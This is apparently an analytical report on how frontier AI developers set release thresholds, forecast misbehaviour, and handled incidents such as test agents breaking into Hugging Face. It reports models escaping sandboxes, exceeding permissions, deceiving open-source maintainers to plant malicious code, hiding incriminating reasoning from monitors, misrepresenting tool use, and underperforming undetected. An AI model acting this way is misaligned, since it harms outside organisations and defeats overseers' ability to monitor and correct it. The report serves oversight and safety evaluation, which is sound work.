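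Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In UK AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets, and it often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the tests would overstate the danger. But the institute noted that models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before taking unauthorised actions, so attacks on fake targets may still indicate a risk to real ones.

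Deliberate underperformance would undermine capability thresholds more directly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that when the company told the model to do badly on tests, the company's monitors did not detect it. OpenAI presents this as a finding about what Astra can do when instructed, not as evidence that it underperforms of its own accord. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance when it monitored the use of Claude Mythos 5.1.

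The finding does not weaken the case for Astra's Critical rating, because a high score still shows that a model has an ability. However, a score below a threshold is no longer enough to clear a model. The developer also needs other evidence that the model lacks the ability, such as results from experts who worked hard to make it succeed.

### Forecasts from past conversations

Tests built from real use can avoid some of these problems. They include ordinary requests that nobody would think to put in a test, and they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI has used such tests to forecast misbehaviour numerically, then compared the forecasts with what happened after launch.

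OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and the accompanying paper by Williams and colleagues describe the method. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, stripped of information that could identify users. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. An AI system searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders with fixed instructions count the known kinds. The resulting rates are the forecast. After launch, the same graders examine a sample of real conversations with the new model.

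The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Over several releases, half of the forecast rates of misbehaviour were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate. For example, if misbehaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast off by a factor of 1.5 would have been 15 or about 6.7. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, which used conversations in which models had previously misbehaved, were right in 7 of the 13.

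The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed before launch but had a rate more than three times the limit afterwards.

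The researchers also compared their forecasts with the simplest alternative, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The forecasts were closer to the observed rate for 11 of the 20 types of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better. Among the 11 types whose rate had changed by at least half, the forecasts were closer for 8. This second result matters more for a release decision, because a developer tests a new model mainly to find out what has changed.

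Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not reproduce ChatGPT's software accurately. Differences between old and new conversations mattered less. The researchers calculated that with a perfect copy of the software, their worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, but they had not yet shown this in a new forecast. Although they fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, they had changed their software after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

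A forecast can also look accurate when it is too low, because the same graders are used for the later count and may miss the same misbehaviour both times. Replaying old conversations might have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, which appeared in ordinary use, but only if someone had told a grader to look for it or the search for new problems had found it. That search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But this is only one example, and a fairly common behaviour. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

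GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests.

A developer could use these forecasts in release criteria if it allowed for their errors. It might require the forecast rate of misbehaviour to be well below the highest rate it would accept, with a larger margin for types of misbehaviour it has predicted badly before. It could then measure the rate in real conversations during the first days after launch and roll the model back if the rate exceeded that limit. This would work much like a service-level objective (SLO) for software, with the forecast as an extra check before the canary release.

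Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method without OpenAI's private data. Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. OpenAI used about 100,000 of these conversations, enough to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. With WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use such a test to question a developer's figures, but it would be too imprecise to settle a close decision.

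### Agents and long tasks

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent may change files or send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code and examples of earlier responses. When a judge tried to tell the real session from the simulated one, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

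For Astra, the equivalent figure was 42.6%, so the simulation was somewhat easier to spot. On the same tasks, mentions of being tested were also more than three times as common with Astra as with Sol. OpenAI published these results on the day it released Astra, so it had no public use yet to compare with its forecast. It also cautioned that its staff's coding tasks differ from those of outside customers.

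Anthropic built a test from sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, in which a model had taken a destructive action such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic stopped each session just before that action and had Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 take the next step. Mythos Preview was less destructive, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model the original sessions came from. The test compares models only at moments already known to be dangerous, so it cannot measure how often such moments will arise.

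Anthropic spent 24 hours testing an early version of Mythos Preview for dangerous behaviour before letting staff use it as an agent. It ran about a dozen kinds of test at once, including a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff. The tests found no sign that the model had harmful goals of its own, and Anthropic went ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic said it missed this behaviour because its testing system struggled to imitate very long sessions, the worst behaviour was too rare to show up in a small number of transcripts, and the short deadline encouraged testers to concentrate on obvious failures.

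An accurate forecast of how often a model misbehaves is not enough to predict the total harm. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-behaved model on almost every measure, but thought it probably posed a greater risk from misbehaviour than any of its previous models. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes climbers to more dangerous places. If serious errors per task fell by half while people gave the model three times as many tasks, the number of serious errors would rise by 50%, and some of the new tasks might also be more dangerous. Developers therefore need to recheck their forecasts against real use whenever they give a model less supervision or more users.

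## Has a threshold fixed in advance held back a launch?

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold in its Preparedness Framework. This is the clearest public case of a frontier developer holding back a launch under a rule it had already written. OpenAI released the model four weeks later, after judging its new safeguards sufficient. It had defined the dangerous ability more than a year earlier, but it specified the safeguards only after Astra appeared to have that ability.

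### From warning to release

The first public notice, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), appeared on 7 August. The night before, OpenAI had concluded from experts' assessments and tests over the previous few days that Astra might have a Critical level of cybersecurity ability. It continued internal work on Astra that met stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access, and paused the rest. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training.

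OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The original launch date was unclear, so outsiders cannot measure the delay.

The threshold was not the only cause of the delay. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had no part in the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, quotes a spokesperson who said the release was "delayed a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face". The spokesperson added that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe.

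On 18 August, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads and its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted the training run ten days later. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and said in the same announcement that the safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it made the model widely available, but limited the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure.

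### What OpenAI had fixed beforehand

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, already contained a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach it was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In April 2025, OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The new wording is more cautious because a model can meet it without being able to break into everything. Under the original wording, OpenAI could more easily have argued that Astra fell short of the threshold.

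The rule for release, however, became less definite. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The company would measure that risk by repeating its capability tests on the protected model. In 2025 it abandoned this method as "flawed" and dropped the medium limit. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, which may better show how the protections could fail, but it can release a model with any level of ability if its leaders decide that the safeguards are sufficient. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision divided safety experts.

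The 2025 framework also did not specify which safeguards would end the halt it required for a Critical model, and its examples covered only the lower High level. OpenAI was still working on its planned update on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had worked out its stricter security requirements in the weeks after the break-in.

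On 1 September, OpenAI said that the safeguards for a Critical model had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking well-protected systems with Astra, and had to quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own. OpenAI published these aims together with its conclusion that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

| Part of the rule | Had OpenAI fixed it before August 2026? |
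|---|---|
| The ability that counts as Critical | Yes, in words |
| Test scores that indicate Critical cybersecurity ability | It had published none |
| The immediate consequence | Yes, a halt in development until it had specified safeguards |
| The safeguards that would allow release | No |
| Pass marks for those safeguards | It had published none |
| Who decides | Yes, the chief executive or a delegate |

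OpenAI's response was also narrower than the halt described in its framework. It paused only the work that fell short of its new security requirements and continued smaller-scale training. OpenAI could argue that the halt applied only to a confirmed rating, and that it had specified the safeguards by the time it confirmed Astra's rating. The framework doesn't specify whether failing to rule out Critical ability is enough to trigger a halt, but it requires extra safeguards when OpenAI expects a model to reach Critical, and OpenAI added some.

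### Applying the definition to Astra

OpenAI rated Astra Critical partly because of how it performed when experts had it attack a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. According to OpenAI, Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to take full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

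The security company Irregular also found a large improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have argued that Astra remained below the threshold, because one browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems. It chose the more cautious interpretation, although this made the launch harder. It had also begun to act in August, when it knew only that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Challenger's engineers, by contrast, had to prove the danger.

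OpenAI gives more definite test scores for biology. In one test, a model must solve problems in virology experiments, and OpenAI takes a score of 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves, as a sign that the model may have reached High. Astra scored about 56%. It exceeded the score that suggests High on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treated it as High. The company called this a precaution, partly because two of the tests may be too easy to remain useful.

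Publishing a score does not prove that a developer chose it in advance. OpenAI used four tests, three of them new, to rule out a Critical rating in biology. It set their indicative scores partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It introduced the new tests in the same document as Astra's results, so outsiders cannot check whether it settled on the scores before seeing the results.

### The evidence for release

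OpenAI's first main argument for release was that Astra resisted jailbreaks better than Sol. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Like OpenAI's other fixed jailbreak tests, this one favours newer models. Astra also did worse on cybersecurity, where OpenAI considered it most dangerous, than on any of the other four categories of jailbreak. It refused 97.3% and 98.2% of requests in the two biological categories. These figures exclude the classifiers and monitors that OpenAI added to catch some of what the model lets through.

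The second argument was that Astra was less likely to attack systems it had no permission to access. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol very difficult hacking tasks and placed the answer in a nearby system that was off limits. Sol tried to break into that system in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after the Hugging Face break-in, so a criterion written in 2025 could not have included it.

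The test covered only two kinds of forbidden target. A broader test checked whether the models would respect a restriction when they met an obstacle, such as a message denying them access. Astra tried to get around the restriction in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that a lack of failures in such tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

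OpenAI had published no pass mark for either of its main arguments, though it may have set efficacy thresholds privately. The internal report on Astra's safeguards contains more than the public summary, which leaves out details that could help attackers. Outsiders cannot tell whether 91.5% exceeded a target set in advance or whether OpenAI judged it acceptable after seeing it.

The choice of pass rule could have changed the result. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's refusal rate runs from 88.4% to 94.4%. Astra would have passed if OpenAI had required a measured rate of at least 90%, but failed if OpenAI had required the whole interval to lie above 90%. Both rules sound reasonable, so a developer that chooses between them after the test can decide whether the model passes.

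One of Astra's safeguards had also become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors look for misconduct partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. The company said in the system card that it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that its models behave well, but it did not say what the limit was.

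Restricting access reduced the danger more than the jailbreak figures alone suggest. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% under the special access OpenAI gives to approved defenders. OpenAI conceded in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the restriction also hinders legitimate security work.

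### What outside testers found

Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards in place. According to OpenAI, none found a jailbreak that met its severity criteria, which required a jailbreak to work broadly without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them. These results are useful evidence about misuse, but the public summary doesn't include the severity scores that would have blocked the launch or the amount of testing that OpenAI considered enough.

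Evidence about the model's own behaviour was less reassuring. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked outside targets, including open-source software projects. It invented identities to deceive developers and made genuine contributions to win their trust before submitting malicious code. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

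On 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch, UK AISI reported that Astra attempted supply chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. This complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra was its best-aligned model, though all the attacks took place in simulations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised OpenAI for leaving unfavourable independent findings out of its launch announcement, but OpenAI had included UK AISI's early results and Apollo Research's cautious assessment in the system card.

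The outside findings show why the choice of test matters. A criterion based on the off-limits systems would have favoured Astra over Sol, while one based on attacks against open-source projects might have favoured Sol. The findings do not show that OpenAI was wrong to release Astra.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy at the time required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models.

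Unlike OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic had already written the standards its safeguards had to meet, one for misuse and one for theft of the model's weights. It met the misuse standard mainly with classifiers that block help with weapons. Both standards left room for judgement. The misuse standard, for instance, required safeguards to withstand persistent attacks but set no maximum success rate for attackers.

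Anthropic then changed the security standard on 14 May, eight days before the launch. The revised version no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Such an employee might be able to steal the model without breaking through the defences against outsiders.

Anthropic published the change and may have believed the original standard was impractical or aimed at the wrong threat. The public record does not show that the launch depended on the revision. But the timing makes the revision look like a waiver, and critics had only eight days to object. Writing down safeguards in advance therefore helps only if the company cannot easily rewrite them for a finished model.

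Anthropic announced no delay to Opus 4, but the threshold may still have had an effect. Ideally, a developer has the protections ready by the time a model needs them, and the launch goes ahead on schedule. A delay may mean only that the developer started preparing too late. To tell whether a threshold worked, outsiders need to know what the company would have released without it.

In February 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling them.

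### Other possible cases

There are few other cases to compare. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, but no threshold in its policy required it to. OpenAI had treated earlier models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, and strengthened their safeguards with each launch. According to Forlini, it also shut down an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in, but this followed the attack, not a failed release test.

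There is no well-documented case of a developer cancelling a frontier model because it failed a published criterion. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, since a company has little reason to announce a model it has abandoned. Developers may also retrain a model that fails, and outsiders would see only the later version that passed.

### Did the threshold work?

Astra's Critical rating probably made OpenAI more careful. It led the company to announce a possible danger before it was sure, stop some valuable work and encrypt copies of the model. OpenAI also added monitoring that it had not previously used for outside customers. On 22 September it released two smaller models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the same safeguards as the previous generation. It had rated both only High in cybersecurity. The rating therefore seems to have affected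 how OpenAI protected each model, although the company might have protected Astra more strongly anyway because it was the most capable of the three.

A sceptic could reply that the threshold only determined when OpenAI would start setting its own conditions for release. The company decided how much work to pause, which safeguards to add, how to test them and whether the results were good enough. It then released the model, which was in its commercial interest. Its leaders may have been ready to delay Astra for months if the tests had gone badly, but OpenAI never said which results would have led to a delay.

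Both accounts fit the evidence, because they concern different decisions. A definition written in advance helped delay Astra, though the Hugging Face break-in makes it impossible to say by how much. No published criterion determined when the delay should end, whereas a software team's error budget policy specifies both when a halt starts and when it ends.

OpenAI may have had good reason not to set detailed pass marks in 2025. It could not have known which attacks would matter sixteen months later, and a list of safeguards written then might have omitted the monitoring it later found necessary. But on 7 August it knew which ability worried it, and it still had more than three weeks of safeguard testing ahead. It could have published the main tests and pass marks that day, then added tests as it found new problems, without lowering the original marks. It could have left out any details that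 would help attackers and given them to an outside tester instead, with a date to prove when it had chosen them.

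## Is use by the lab's own staff a safe first stage?

Software companies often try a new version on their own employees before releasing it to customers. If it crashes, the employees know whom to tell, and an engineer can restore the old version. Because the trial is inexpensive and finds the obvious faults, few companies need a release criterion for it.

A frontier model working as an agent can do harm that its user neither asked for nor notices. Inside the company that built it, the model may also have access to source code, research data and model weights. Anthropic reports that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other agent work. One danger it considers is that a model with such access could alter the results of safety research, which would make later harm more likely. Anthropic did not believe Mythos Preview had dangerous goals of this kind.

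A company may also start using a model internally before its safeguards are complete. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Testers sometimes switch off other protections to measure what a model can do without them. If such a model reaches the internet, it can harm people who have never used it.

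### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a cybersecurity test in a supposedly closed environment and went looking for material that would help them solve it. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part. The break-in happened at the research stage, before staff use, so it is only indirect evidence of how a model behaves when employees give it ordinary work. But it shows that a model can damage another company before anyone outside the lab has access to it.

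OpenAI had several warnings:

- **26 May.** Around this date, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents in an unplanned way, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop.
- **5 July.** After a second alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took it offline, and cybersecurity tests resumed two days later.
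- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face.
- **19 July.** A third alert led OpenAI to stop the test. It found the link to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

By the third alert, agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days, and the break-in had ended six days earlier. Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it.

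The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into four accounts on four public services, though OpenAI had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's research systems were also affected. Agents obtained credentials for the service that stores the company's secrets, and may have exposed a few internal systems to the internet. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

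OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it on 25 July. It had reported two days earlier that all work with the prototype's model family had ended, but on 29 July it found another version still running and shut it down. It then paused some other training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI concluded that the protections in its commercial products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. In that respect its customers were better protected than Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

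OpenAI also accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs. On 27 June, on-call staff had to judge whether the activity was serious enough to stop the test. A rule that any unplanned use of the network ends a run would have spared them that decision. It might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI stopped the tests after the second alert and then restarted them too soon. The rule would also have had to specify what engineers must establish before a restart. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know the significance of the agents' messages to each other, much as senior NASA officials did not know about the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters.

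### A faster stop in September

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's network restrictions and used a public chatbot. In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the monitors did detect the agent.

OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that resuming required both proof that the gap was closed and further attempts by testers to break through the barriers. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

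This response was closer to a software team's error budget policy than the delay of GPT-6 Astra had been, because OpenAI said during the pause what would end it, though not how much testing would be enough. The pause covered far more work than the first response in July, although the agent had apparently done no damage, so OpenAI was in effect working with an error budget of zero for this kind of failure.

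### Anthropic's late discoveries

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude online. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, and staff found it only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

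In all four incidents, Claude was trying to solve the exercise it had been given. Anthropic therefore thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out an attack. This is less reassuring about staff use because in October the company reported milder misbehaviour during work unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained restricted data or evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

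*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, says the tasks included web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. In most cases Claude could not finish the task as instructed and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but acknowledged that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. Its employees presumably do too. The company switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its security and monitoring were adequate, and set no fixed length for the pause.

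Anthropic has also built a classifier that acts before harm is done, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Reviews before staff use

A lab that kept a model away from staff until it was provably safe would lose a way to find faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company gave to a limited number of employees. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Both companies now review a model before staff use it more widely.

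| Review | What the developer checks | Who can stop the model | Public pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before wide staff use of Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Whether the model is likely to damage internal systems | Anthropic; no outsider is known to have had a veto | None known |
| OpenAI, before staff use of Astra, 2026 | Alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as intended | A failed evaluation blocks staff use, but OpenAI's safety overview does not name who declares a failure | None in the overview |
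| OpenAI, between research and staff use, November 2026 | Whether the model behaves as intended, and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions | OpenAI, through a safety review | None known |
| OpenAI, between staff use and release, November 2026 | Further safety tests, alerts from staff use, and outside tests of its most capable models | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | None known |

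Anthropic held its first such review for Mythos Preview, because early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. The review lasted 24 hours. The model passed, and wide staff use of an early version began on 24 February. The most worrying behaviour appeared only during that use, and an extra day or two of testing would have done little to reveal the rarest failures.

For Astra, OpenAI combined what it called a "blocking alignment evaluation process" with stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model did, including its written reasoning. A test that can block use is an improvement on one that only informs a decision. But without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell how badly a model would have to behave before OpenAI kept it from its staff. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quoted Amelia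 Glaese, a vice president of research, who said that requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see". Varying the requirements is sensible only if OpenAI writes them down for each level in advance.

By 18 November, OpenAI had made it routine to review a model between research and staff use. This review matters a great deal because employees can then use the model with access to the internet and company systems. During research, models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models try to break the barriers. If a model gets online anyway, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically, so on-call staff no longer have to make the decision they faced on 27 June. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and output stops if the control system fails. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI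 has held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a gap in its rules for internal use. It requires only protection against theft for a model rated High in AI self-improvement, although a model that speeds up AI research does so largely inside the lab. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating in November. That model is also rated Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of Critical models, whether or not it plans to release them. The framework would not require these safeguards for a model rated High only in self-improvement.

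Most people who can stop a company from using its own model are employees of that company. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can halt releases, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally requested two delays, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. But authority over releases does not clearly extend to a model that the company uses only internally.

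Outsiders have begun to see more of the internal stages. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four research and safety organisations would become "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models and training processes. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Assessors who could talk freely to employees might have learned of the warnings in May and June, which did not reach everyone who needed them.

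### Counting failures before launch

The first release criterion has to apply before employees get the model, and it has to protect people outside the company as well as employees. Frontier developers' models have already harmed outsiders during tests. A software team can leave its staff trial out of its error budget, which starts when customers send requests, because a crash on an employee's phone doesn't affect customers.

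Parts of such a criterion could be numerical. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated monitoring followed by a human response, which the company tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Before staff use begins, OpenAI could require the monitors to catch a set share of those cases and engineers to halt the model within the promised 35 seconds in a drill.

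A model that shows no serious failures in review could still have rare ones, so the developer should widen staff use gradually. Suppose a model completes 3,000 agent tasks in the review without a serious unauthorised action. By the rule of three, the true rate of such actions could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, if employees gave the model 20,000 tasks a day, it would take about 20 such actions daily. If a small group gave it 200 tasks a day, it would take about one every five days, and engineers would have time to respond.

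During this period, the developer could count minor failures and stop expanding use if the count reaches a set limit. One serious failure, such as entering another organisation's systems, should be enough to halt use. The count should carry over into the decision on public release, so that a model with a bad record among staff does not start again from zero.

The count should begin when a model first receives tools that could affect anything outside its test environment, even if the developer never intends to release the model. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state's attorney general, AI agents had escaped from test environments. A budget that began with staff use would have excluded the break-in at Hugging Face, because the prototype was still in research.

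## How has staged access for outside users worked?

A developer can release a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to a few outsiders, and then to successively wider groups. Between stages, the developer can watch for malicious users and study possible harms, which usually takes weeks or months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Developers have staged access in two ways. In 2019 OpenAI limited how capable the public version of GPT-2 was by releasing larger and larger versions over time. In 2026 Anthropic limited who could use its Mythos models by giving them to selected organisations first.

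### GPT-2's four versions

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that predicted the next word in a text. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse, so it published only a version less than a tenth of the size.

That first announcement did not promise any larger versions. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and did not adopt the policy it named "staged release" until May.

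| Version published in 2019 | Time until the next | What OpenAI said beforehand about going further | What it reported before the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, 14 February | About three months | It would discuss the strategy again in six months | Many positive uses |
| 355 million, May | About three months | Research on bias, detection and misuse might give it the confidence to publish more | People found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones, and detecting them was hard |
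| 774 million, 20 August | 11 weeks | It planned to publish the full model in a few months, unless partners' findings or malicious use changed its mind | No strong evidence of misuse |
| 1.5 billion, 5 November | | | |

Anyone could download the published versions. From May, OpenAI also shared the larger, unpublished ones with partners. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model. Teams at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin worked on bias and detection.

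In the Cornell research, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious. It also estimated that a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s.

The target is strict because most text is written by people, so even a small error rate produces many false accusations. Suppose that 10,000 of a million articles are machine-written, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine-written articles. It will catch 9,500 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. At 99.9% accuracy, it will catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

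By November, OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI considered this too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone, but published the model anyway, partly so that others could work on detection. If OpenAI had made its August estimate a release criterion, the full model would have failed.

OpenAI gave more weight to a second Cornell survey, in which people rated the credibility of the text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI said the small increase over the 774-million version made it more inclined to publish the full model. But most of the rise from the 355-million version had come with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already published. A comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the 355-million version, would have shown the whole increase of 0.84 points.

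The lack of evidence of misuse was also hard to interpret, because GPT-2 ran on other people's computers, where OpenAI could not observe it. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI said it kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had adopted a staged release for its own language model, Grover.

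OpenAI's plan was fairly firm about moving toward the last release. Misuse or certain findings could stop that release, but OpenAI didn't specify how much misuse, or what sort of finding, would be enough.

A stage also ends early if the developer can't keep the next group of users out. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

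### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

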